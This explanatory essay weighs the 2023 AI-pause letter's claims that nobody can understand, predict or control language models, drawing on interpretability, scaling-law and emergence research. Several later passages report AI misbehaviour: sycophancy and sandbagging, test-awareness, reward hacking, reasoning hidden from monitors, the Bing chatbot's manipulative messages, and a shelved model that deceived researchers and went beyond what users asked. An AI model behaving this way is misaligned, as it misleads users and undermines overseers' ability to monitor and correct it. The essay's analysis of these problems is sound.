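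Other results were less tidy. When the researchers disabled the main copying heads, the gap shrank by only 5 percent, because other heads did the copying instead. Some heads consistently made the right answer less likely. The researchers suspect that these heads reduce the model's confidence and so limit the penalty for its mistakes, but did not establish this.

The hardest test was for missing parts. If the 26 heads were the whole explanation, removing some of them should have damaged the isolated circuit and the full model by the same amount. A deliberate search found combinations of heads for which the two differed by as much as 3.09, or 87 percent of the original gap. The full model must therefore have had ways of choosing the name that the circuit did not include.

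The study also left out the model's other main type of layer, which contains the neurons that OpenAI later tried to label. Removing any one of these layers except the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task at all. Wang and colleagues left the role of these layers for future work.

Even a complete version of this circuit would explain only the choice between two names. The model gave "Mary" an average probability of 49 percent, and the rest went to other continuations. This may be why *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a study of the same task, reports an accuracy of only about 80 percent. The study probably counts an answer as right only if the correct name is more probable than every other word.

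### Why "not fully" is accurate and "not at all" is false

None of the researchers on the GPT-2 circuit made GPT-2. They worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and the University of California, Berkeley, and could study the model because OpenAI had published its weights. So four months before the letter, people other than the creators could explain a good part of how a language model performs one task, and had tested the explanation by altering the model. The claim that "no one can understand" such models was false if it meant that nobody understands anything about how they work.

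The claim that their creators did not fully understand these models is clearly right. The circuit study was, as far as its authors knew, the most detailed of its kind, but it covered one narrow task in a model more than a thousand times smaller than ChatGPT and left a large part of the mechanism unexplained. OpenAI's neuron study covered much more but explained each part in much less detail. Neither study provided a general way to find out why a model had produced a particular answer.

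A defender of the letter could reasonably reply that it was about GPT-4 and its successors, not a small model from 2019. Nobody had published a comparable circuit for GPT-4, and outsiders did not have its weights. It was also unclear how much of the small model's circuit would carry over to larger models. When Wang and colleagues first looked at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, they again found that a small number of heads directly affected the answer, but some of those heads did not attend to either name. In March 2023, it would have been defensible to say that people understood almost nothing about particular mechanisms in GPT-4. But its makers understood its design and training procedure, so OpenAI's own phrase, "very limited", still describes the situation better than "no one can understand".

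### Tracing answers in 2025

Most neurons seemed to respond to a jumble of unrelated things, which had limited OpenAI's study and remained researchers' main difficulty after 2023. The usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Anthropic and others dealt with this by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to find combinations of neurons that correspond to single concepts. They called these combinations features.

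In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. One stood for "genres of music that express discontent". When researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations, which is good evidence that the feature did what its label suggested. But Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be about 3 percent or less of the total.

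Anthropic had also begun to trace how features lead to an answer. When the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". This answers the "why" question for one output of a commercial model, which nobody could have done in 2023. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that this tracing gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Amodei said that researchers had found only a small number of such circuits by hand, out of the millions he expected a model to contain.

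He was nonetheless optimistic. He set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and said he would bet on a dependable diagnostic scan for advanced models within five to ten years. In one exercise, researchers had trained a fault into a model and asked several teams to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

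Yet in 2025 Amodei, by then the head of a company that makes these models, repeated the claim from 2023. He wrote that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and explained that when a model summarises a document, nobody knows "at a specific or precise level" why it chooses certain words over others. In December 2025 Anthropic still had a similar line at the top of its interpretability page, "nobody really knows how they work internally", although the page went on to list the company's discoveries about how they work.

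### Neurons and weights in 2026

Cammarata, who started OpenAI's neuron project, now thinks the field gave up on neurons too early. In his 2026 essay he argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition, and that poor tools and flaws in older network designs made neurons' roles look more mixed than they are. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, where he examined Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and inspect). He estimates that roughly 90 percent of its neurons have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent.

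The rise from 1.7 to 90 percent does not measure progress on a single scale, because the models are different, the explanations come from better tools, and the standard for success has changed. Cammarata says that the 90 percent figure depends on what one counts as "one thing", and he presents the essay as a working hypothesis. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), adds more systematic support. It reports that neurons have short, accurate descriptions that help predict when a neuron will be active, which is the kind of test that most neurons in GPT-2 had failed.

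Not everyone accepts this picture. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, an Anthropic study from August, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still treat superposition as the main obstacle to reading a network like a computer program. They add that even if researchers had a perfect list of concepts, some of the connections between them would be large and look important while being useless or harmful to the model. The pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, admires the Goodfire results but points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether they apply to models with unpublished designs. Cammarata reports similar findings in open models with trillions of weights, so size alone is unlikely to prevent the results from applying.

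Language models have also been used to interpret other networks. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small network and asked which video game the network had learned to play. Without using tools, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered Breakout, with 99 percent confidence. In another experiment, it examined a small Qwen language model that tended to get stuck in loops while reasoning. It traced the fault to particular weights and changed 0.016 percent of the model's weights, or about 130,000. The Qwen model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent.

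*LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) argues that a skilled human researcher could have done the same. The game network's inputs corresponded directly to squares on the screen and had labels such as "agent", and three lines of code could draw a map that made several of the games easy to recognise. Goedecke also notes that the Qwen model's problem was one specific fault, which its makers had already described, rather than a lack of mathematical ability. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) adds that some of the eight experiments rest on thousands of trials and others on three or four toy problems. The ability does not seem to require the very best model, since *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) reports that one of the examples worked on a laptop.

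If Goedecke is right, we learn less from the result about GPT-6 Astra than about how readable small networks are. The repair is also better evidence than the guessing game, because it worked. Changing a few weights based on a diagnosis, and seeing the predicted improvement, tests the diagnosis in much the same way as Nanda and colleagues tested theirs. But these networks are tiny compared with GPT-6 Astra, and fixing one fault does not require understanding everything else.

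Explanations written by AI systems need such tests, because they can sound expert even when the system has not inspected the network. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the name circuit in GPT-2 small. The outline is broadly right, but GPT-5 describes the heads it lists as those reported in earlier publications, and it credits the discovery to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research. It was apparently recalling the literature, at least in part, which it could not do for a network that nobody had studied.

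As these results came in, two of the largest interpretability teams stopped treating a complete explanation as their main goal. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems more directly related to safety. Its members include Neel Nanda, who had worked out how the small network adds, and Arthur Conmy, one of the researchers on the GPT-2 circuit.

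Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had long aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms" of neural networks. It now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved and detecting misbehavior as it happens. Lindsey does not say that full understanding is impossible. Some of the newer methods aim for less detail. In *Circuits Updates*, for example, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved tool that reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation but does not explain every step that produced them.

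One of Lindsey's reasons for the change is that developers have relied heavily on reading the reasoning a model writes out while solving a problem. This was never a fully reliable guide, as Bowman pointed out in 2023, and it may be becoming less reliable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

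## What developers could predict and what they could control

People can sometimes predict what they cannot explain. Babylonian astronomers forecast eclipses from records of earlier ones without knowing what causes an eclipse. Even if nobody could explain how GPT-4 works, its makers might still have been able to predict what it would do, though the letter denied this too.

OpenAI very accurately forecast GPT-4's average error, which measures how badly a model guesses the next piece of text across a large sample. Specific skills, such as adding three-digit numbers, were much harder to forecast, although OpenAI successfully predicted performance on most of one coding test. Nobody had a general way to predict a model's reply to a particular prompt without running the model. The claim that no one can predict these systems was therefore false for average error and largely true for skills and individual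 replies.

### The forecast of GPT-4's average error

A training run as large as GPT-4's costs too much to repeat until the settings are right. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company dealt with this. It developed training methods that behave predictably at every scale, so that small, cheap runs would show what the large one was going to do. Engineers then fitted a scaling law, a curve that relates a model's error to the computation spent on training it:

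L(C) = aCᵇ + c

L is the model's final loss, the average of the error −ln p over many pieces of text, and C is the amount of computation. The other three numbers come from fitting the curve to the small runs. Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as C grows. The last term, c, is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain however much computation the company used. It remains because text is never fully predictable. For example, many different words could reasonably follow "She bought a".

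Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full run uses 1 unit of computation and the developers have completed three small runs, the largest with one ten-thousandth of a unit.

| Computation | Loss | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00000001 | 3.52 | |
| 0.000001 | 2.59 | 0.93 |
| 0.0001 | 2.00 | 0.59 |
| 0.01 (forecast) | 1.63 | 0.37 |
| 1 (forecast) | 1.40 | 0.23 |

The fitted curve has a = 0.4, b = −0.1 and c = 1. On this curve, each hundredfold increase in computation reduces the loss by about 63 percent as much as the previous one did. If that pattern continues for two more hundredfold increases, the full run should finish with a loss of 1.40. At that loss, the model typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of about 25 percent, compared with 14 percent for the best small run.

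OpenAI's real forecast extrapolated over a similar range. None of the small models used more than one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and Bowman notes that the smallest prototype used about one ten-billionth. Shortly after the main run started, and without looking at any partial results, the company predicted GPT-4's loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. The prediction was highly accurate. Bowman considered this kind of precision unusual in the history of software. It also helped teams raise money, because they could ask for many millions of dollars with reasonable confidence that the model would work.

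The Future of Life Institute must have known of this result, or could have, because the letter's notes cite the report. A defender of the letter could fairly answer that nobody worries about average error. The formula gives a single number for a whole body of text, so the curve does not show whether a fall from 2.00 to 1.40 came from better guesses about punctuation or from better reasoning about what a program does.

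### Coding problems and a reversed trend

OpenAI also tried to forecast something closer to a skill. HumanEval is a set of short programming exercises in the language Python, and a model's pass rate on an exercise is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that the pass rates roughly followed another power law:

−E_P[log(pass_rate(C))] = αC⁻ᵏ

The left side is the average of −log(pass rate) over a set of problems P, and α and k are positive constants. With natural logarithms, a problem that a model solves once in a hundred attempts contributes 4.6 to the average, and one that it solves half the time contributes 0.7. As computation grows, the average falls towards zero, the value for a model that solves every problem on every attempt.

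The small models for this forecast used at most one thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty, based on the small models' performance, and registered its predictions before GPT-4 had finished training. The report plots the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as good. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

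OpenAI left the 15 hardest problems out of the forecast. If a small model never solves a problem, its pass rate is zero and the logarithm of that rate is infinite, so there is no curve to extend. The company therefore used only problems that every model solved at least once when given enough attempts. The method could forecast how much a weak skill would improve, but not when a new one would appear.

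Even a visible trend could lead developers to a wrong prediction. A contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize had collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. One task, Hindsight Neglect, tests whether a model can judge a decision to take a bet without being swayed by the outcome. For example, a man who accepts a 90 percent chance of losing $100 for a 10 percent chance of winning $20 has made a bad decision even if he wins. Performance on this task had been falling as models grew, so anyone extrapolating from the smaller models would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but it reversed the trend. OpenAI presented the result as an example of how "certain capabilities remain hard to predict".

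### Skills that nobody forecast

The letter's phrase "emergent capabilities" comes from a line of research that was less than a year old at the time. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that only the larger models had. On a graph of performance against computation for such an ability, performance stays close to random guessing over a long range and then rises steeply. Extending the flat early part of the graph would therefore predict no improvement.

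Arithmetic is one example. On three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero even as computation grew by several orders of magnitude. Performance then jumped at 13 billion weights. Google's LaMDA made a similar jump only at 68 billion. Sums with four or five digits needed the full GPT-3, with 175 billion weights.

A test called Word in Context provides better evidence about the creators themselves, because GPT-3's makers did not foresee that more scale would be enough to beat chance on it. The test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one worked example. The OpenAI researchers who built it suggested that its design or training objective might be to blame, and they proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Wei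 and colleagues point out that Google later got above chance without that change, by training PaLM, a model of the same broad design with 540 billion weights.

Developers could also miss skills that a finished model already had. Bowman gives two examples from GPT-3. Researchers seem to have discovered only after training that it could learn a new task from a handful of examples in a single prompt. Several months after the model became widely available to the public, they discovered that it did better on hard problems when asked to write out its reasoning. Bowman compares investing in a larger model to "buying a mystery box", because the company can be confident that it will get valuable new skills but can't be confident which ones.

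He also cites a forecasting competition from the summer of 2021, in which experienced forecasters had access to experts and a cash incentive to be right. They predicted how well the best language models would do on two tests in each of the next four years. Within one year, results had passed the consensus forecast for 2024. The forecasters had underestimated the speed of progress even on skills defined in advance.

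These cases have limits as evidence. Wei and colleagues stress that the model size at which a skill appears is not fixed, since better training data can lower it. On a broad exam of academic knowledge, DeepMind's Chinchilla rose above chance with 70 billion weights, while its earlier model Gopher needed 280 billion, though both used about the same amount of computation. Some of the apparent suddenness might also come from how researchers score the tests.

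### Whether the jumps come from the scoring

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo made that objection in 2023. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument that emergent abilities may be a mirage created by the choice of metric. All-or-nothing scores such as exact match jump sharply, while the probabilities the model assigns to each piece of the answer improve smoothly and predictably.

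For example, suppose an answer has ten characters, the model has the same chance of getting each one right, and the test gives credit only if all ten are correct.

| Chance of getting each character right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 98% | 81.7% |

The left column rises steadily, but in the right column a model appears to have no ability until it gets about 70 percent of the characters right, and then it improves very quickly. A developer who tracked the left column would have expected the change.

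Wei and colleagues had considered this possibility the year before. On six of the tasks with sudden jumps, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose scores were still at chance. They did not think this settled the matter, because jumps also occurred in multiple-choice tests, where a model does not have to get every part of a long answer right, and because the smooth improvement in loss did not let them predict the model size at which the score would start to rise.

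*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replies directly to the objection, arguing that some of the smooth metrics measure the wrong thing. It gives the example of the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between a model's probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. On a test with four options, each correct equally often, a model that always puts all its confidence in option A averages 1.5, while a model that gives every option 25 percent gets 0.75. The second model scores twice as well, although neither can tell a right answer from a wrong one. A smooth curve on this metric can therefore show progress before the model has learned anything about the questions.

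The same study proposes a different definition of emergence, which *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes. An ability is emergent if models with a higher pretraining loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. Performance then jumps at a certain loss, whatever the model's size, even when measured with smooth metrics. This would help developers, who can forecast loss, but they would also need to know the loss at which each skill appears. So far they have mostly learned that by training a model that has the skill.

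*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies another obstacle to prediction, which arises in multiple-choice tests. Forecasting the probability a model gives the correct option is not enough to predict its score, because the score also depends on how the model spreads the remaining probability over the wrong options. A model that gives the correct option 30 percent answers correctly if the other three have 25, 25 and 20 percent, but wrongly if one of them has 50 percent. The paper suggests that researchers could design tests whose results are easier to forecast.

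Schaeffer and his co-authors were probably right about some of the best-known jumps, particularly those in arithmetic with exact-match scoring. But they mainly dispute that the jumps were sudden, and a gradual change can still surprise people. Developers can use a smooth metric only if they know which skill to measure. No metric would have revealed that GPT-3 did better when it wrote out its reasoning, because nobody had thought to test that. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a literature survey, still describes such abilities as hard to predict by extrapolating from smaller models.

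### Computation and loss as guides in 2026

The Future of Life Institute relied on a prediction of its own when it proposed the pause. In its FAQ, it called a model's total training computation "a good proxy for how powerful it is" and attributed this view to most researchers. If so, a government could estimate a model's power before anyone trained it, and the institute suggested that a pause might apply to all training runs above some threshold. This is in slight tension with the claim that nobody can predict these systems, but both can be true if "powerful" means generally capable and "predict" refers to particular skills.

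Training computation was a reasonable proxy for capability in the models of the time. Bowman notes that the first three GPT models hardly differ in design, and that GPT-3 used about 20,000 times as much training computation as the first. By late 2026 the proxy had become much weaker. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared several measures of model capability in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed account on a Chinese news site, Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capability, and that computation now indicates much less about a model than its loss does.

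Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. California and New York use that number as the threshold for their rules on the most advanced models. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, adds that this count includes training after pretraining. One reply points out that because the claim covers only "most" of the models, Anthropic's strongest could have used more.

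Loss is also an imperfect guide to skills because it describes a model after pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text, and so misses whatever reinforcement learning adds later. The table gives some of the figures that 凤凰网 reports. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many tests. Each company measures loss in its own way, so loss can be compared only between models from the same company.

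| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A perfect forecast of loss would have missed the entire 22-point rise from GPT-4o to o3 and ranked GPT-4.5 above o3, when o3 was clearly the more capable model. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became far more useful. Kaplan still calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His reservations are about using it as a limit that companies agree not to cross.

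The trend in loss has not been steady either. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. From 2022 to early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. This does not contradict the GPT-4 forecast, which compared models that OpenAI had trained by the same methods. But a company can forecast its next run and still be badly wrong about where it will be in two years, once its methods have changed. Part of the acceleration may be a measurement artefact, since OpenAI acknowledges that its test dataset is small.

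OpenAI had published those figures in November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that companies agree on common limits based partly on loss. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's best internal model had a loss of 0.732 at the time. "I don't know what those capabilities will be," he adds, "and we may not be testing for them today."

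Three and a half years after Bowman's mystery box comparison, the chief scientist of the company that made GPT-4 describes the same situation. He can roughly predict the loss of the next important models, and he expects them to do new things, but he cannot list those things. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said of the same graph that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point.

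### Replies to particular prompts

In 2023, developers had no general way to predict a model's answer to a prompt without running the model. Researchers had used their knowledge of a mechanism in GPT-2 small to predict when it would confuse two names, but nobody had such knowledge for most of what GPT-4 did. Chat programs also usually choose each word partly at random, according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different replies. The company can make the reply repeatable by switching off the randomness, but it still has to run the model to find out what the reply is.

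A company also cannot test every prompt in advance. With a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces of text, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts just ten pieces long. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test. Developers therefore test a sample and measure how often a given result occurs. OpenAI, for instance, collected 5,214 prompts from users and asked people to compare answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 without knowing which was which. The people comparing them preferred GPT-4's answer 70.2 percent of the time.

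Such a rate is a prediction that should hold for similar prompts from similar users. But it does not identify the prompts on which GPT-4 will do worse, and it may not hold when people use the model in ways the sample did not include. This also limits control, because a company cannot correct a reply in advance if it has not foreseen it.

### What reliable control would require

The letter said that nobody could "reliably control" these systems, but did not define the phrase. A reasonable strict definition is that a developer can guarantee acceptable behaviour in every situation likely to arise. A hypothetical chatbot that held ten million conversations a day and went badly wrong in one in 10,000 would have a thousand bad conversations daily. Its developer would have a great deal of influence over its behaviour, but not reliable control by this definition.

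Bowman used a similar standard when he wrote that there were no reliable techniques for steering language models. He discussed the training on example conversations and human rankings that Russell described to the senators, as well as *prompting*, which means writing a text that the model is likely to continue in the desired way. For example, a model given "The translation of 'cat' in French is" will probably supply the French word. These methods all produce useful systems, and OpenAI reported that its later training made GPT-4 more factual and better at keeping to the behaviour the company wanted. But Bowman wrote that the methods cannot guarantee appropriate behaviour in every plausible situation, or even make a model try to behave as appropriately as its skills allow.

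He expected more capable models to be more likely to learn the general rule a developer has in mind, because they have a better grasp of human concepts. But he also expected them to be better at recognising the circumstances in which they are trained, so a model may learn to behave well in those circumstances and competently do something else outside them. One result is *sycophancy*, in which a model gives answers that flatter the user's stated opinions. Another is *sandbagging*, in which a model is more likely to endorse a common misconception when the user seems poorly educated.

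Anthropic's figures from 2026 fit both expectations. 凤凰网 reports that Kaplan compared four models that had gone through the same later stages of training. An automated audit scored each one for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what its developers intended. The score (lower is better) fell from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest and most capable, so the stronger models apparently learned good behaviour more thoroughly. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have scored well partly because it behaved better under observation. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary.

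According to the same account, Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, practice tasks that reward a model for success. If the reward in one of them is badly designed, intense training can teach the model to pursue the score instead of the task. The people who write the rewards have a lot of influence over how the model behaves, but they don't always get the behavior they wanted.

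### The Bing chatbot

A well-known failure of this kind happened shortly before the letter. In February 2023, Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited number of users. During a long conversation with Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, the chatbot wrote that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft confirmed in March that the chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4, the only model named in the letter.

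Bowman describes the system's behaviour as "bizarre" and "manipulative", and stresses that it appeared despite extensive testing before launch. He thinks it likely that problems related to sycophancy and sandbagging played some role. This is a well-informed outsider's cautious guess, and as far as the public record shows, nobody traced the messages to a mechanism inside the model.

The episode supports the letter on both prediction and control. Microsoft had strong commercial reasons to prevent such conversations and had tested for problems, but did not foresee this one. Within days, the company limited each conversation to five exchanges, because the strangest replies tended to come late in long ones. This restriction gave Microsoft back some control over the chatbot without anyone having to find out why the model had produced those replies.

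### Control by not releasing a model

The linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of the letter, replied that the creators of ChatGPT and similar systems could certainly control them, simply by not making them so easily available to the public.

She was right that no technical obstacle prevented this. OpenAI chose to release ChatGPT and could have withdrawn it, and talk of systems that nobody can control tends to obscure that choice. But her reply concerns control over a model's release, which is different from control over its behaviour. Keeping a car with unreliable brakes in the garage prevents it from hurting anyone, but doesn't make the brakes reliable. Likewise, withholding a model lets a company control who is exposed to its behaviour, but doesn't help it guarantee what that behaviour will be.

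The letter also called for companies to use their power to hold back. It criticized a race to "develop and deploy" ever stronger systems, and its call for a pause makes sense only if the laboratories are able to stop. Its demand was narrower than Bender's point, however, because the pause covered only the training of more powerful models, so ChatGPT could have stayed online.

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release a model, as Bender had said a company could. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on the 28th that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what a user had asked for without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because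 it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, particularly in handling tasks without human help.

The decision is good evidence both that a leading developer can control deployment, even at considerable commercial cost, and that developers still lacked reliable control over what training produces. OpenAI presumably did not want a deceptive model, and it had three and a half more years of experience than when the letter appeared, but it got one anyway and found out by testing. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company could discard a model and try again, but it could not specify in advance how the next one would turn out.

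Withholding a model from customers does not remove every risk, because the company's own staff may still use it. Jain said OpenAI wants its development work to be safe inside the company as well as after a release. Withholding a model also works only if the tests reveal the problem. They did for GPT-6.1 Astra, but Pachocki wrote two months later that developers should expect models to become even more aware of when they are being trained or evaluated.

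## Withheld, unexamined and unexplained: three reasons a model may not be understood

In 2023, developers could read every weight in their models but could not fully explain or predict what the models did. Most other people could not read the weights. OpenAI had not disclosed how large GPT-4 was or what text it was trained on, so part of what outsiders did not understand about the model was known within the company.

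Jenna Burrell, a sociologist of technology, separated these situations into three forms of opacity in her 2016 paper *How the machine thinks*, about systems such as spam filters and credit scoring. The first is deliberate secrecy by companies or governments. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read code and would learn little from seeing it. The third comes from machine learning itself and the scale at which people have to use it.

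One of Burrell's examples is a spam filter that gives each word in an email a weight and adds up the weights. Anyone can read the weights, but they do not include the reason a person would give for distrusting the email, such as that a stranger is offering a share of a fortune in return for help moving it. Nobody is hiding that reason, and a better programmer would not find it in the weights either.

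Technical illiteracy matters in public debate, because someone who has never heard of weights can't easily tell a secret from an unsolved problem. But OpenAI's engineers can read code, so it has no bearing on whether "not even their creators" understand these systems. Burrell's list also has no obvious place for a company that holds its training data but has never looked through it. For large language models, a slightly different division is more useful:

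- *Withheld information* is what a company knows about its model and does not publish. Only outsiders lack it.
- *Unexamined data* is training data that a company holds and could inspect but has not documented. Outsiders do not know what is in it, and neither does the company, whether by choice or neglect.
- *Mechanistic opacity* is the condition that Russell described to the senators, in which full access to a model's weights and data does not reveal how it works. It affects everyone.

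The table gives a question of each kind about GPT-4.

| Source of ignorance | Question | Who knew the answer in March 2023 | How to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld information | How many weights does GPT-4 have? | OpenAI | Ask OpenAI to publish the number |
| Unexamined data | Does the training text contain a certain person's medical history? | Possibly nobody | Search the text |
| Mechanistic opacity | Why did GPT-4 give this answer and not another? | Nobody | Study the model's internal parts |

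### Training data that nobody had read

The idea of unexamined data comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues criticised the race to build larger language models. The Future of Life Institute cited the paper in the first note to its letter. Bender and colleagues warned of "documentation debt", in which datasets become "both undocumented and too large to document post hoc". The phrase is adapted from "technical debt", programmers' term for shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. They recommended budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting only as much data as could be documented within that budget.

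Russell said ChatGPT had learned from several hundred billion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need almost 7,000 years to get through 300 billion. A program can search the text far faster, but only for things somebody has thought to look for.

OpenAI gives a small example in its report on GPT-4. While checking whether the training data included tests planned for the model's evaluation, the company found portions of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, "inadvertently mixed into the training set". They were there even though the BIG-bench files contained a distinctive string of characters that developers could use to filter them out. OpenAI then left BIG-bench out of its results.

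To check whether test questions were in GPT-4's training data, OpenAI chose three random 50-character passages from each question, ignoring spaces and symbols, and searched the data for them. If any of the three turned up, the company counted the question as included. By this measure, the training data included a minority of the questions in the bar exam and the other exams that OpenAI advertised, so the company rescored each exam without those questions and reported the lower of the two scores. The method can miss a question that appears in the data in slightly different words.

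Nobody at OpenAI seems to have known about the BIG-bench material before the check. The company had all the information and could find the problem just by looking, without understanding anything about GPT-4's inner workings. In contrast, it deliberately included part of the practice material for GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and said so in the report.

Publishing a dataset does not mean that anyone has examined it. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. It did not release the collection, so outsiders built an imitation, OpenWebText, and published it in 2019. In March 2023, the data company Nomic made a map of its contents. Schmidt (2023), in *Calling it shut on OpenAI*, described how easy it was to find "awful stuff" in the dataset. Schmidt worked at Nomic, so he had some interest in showing that such maps are useful, but he also invited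 readers to try the map for themselves.

Schmidt added that he had "no idea" whether OpenAI had filtered similar pages out of GPT-3's data. He could not have known, because outsiders cannot tell a company that will not say what is in its data from one that has never checked.

Examining the data thoroughly would still not explain the model. Nanda and colleagues knew all the training data for their small adding network and still had to analyze its internal workings to learn its method. Someone with full knowledge of GPT-4's training text might know that it included a certain legal case, but not whether or how GPT-4 used the case to answer a question.

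### What OpenAI kept secret about GPT-4

The report on GPT-4 runs to 98 pages, but only a few sentences are about how OpenAI made the model. In them, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 is a transformer that learned to predict text from a mixture of public and licensed data and was then adjusted with human feedback. It withheld any further details about the design, including the model's size, and about the hardware, the amount of computation, how it put the data together and the training method. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models, and promised to share more with outside parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

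OpenAI must have known nearly everything on that list. A developer has to decide how many weights a network will have before training it, and has to pay for the chips. The competitive reason for secrecy makes sense only if the company knew something its rivals would have liked to know. The secrecy is therefore evidence that OpenAI understood a good deal about how to produce GPT-4, but it isn't evidence either way about whether the company understood how GPT-4 works.

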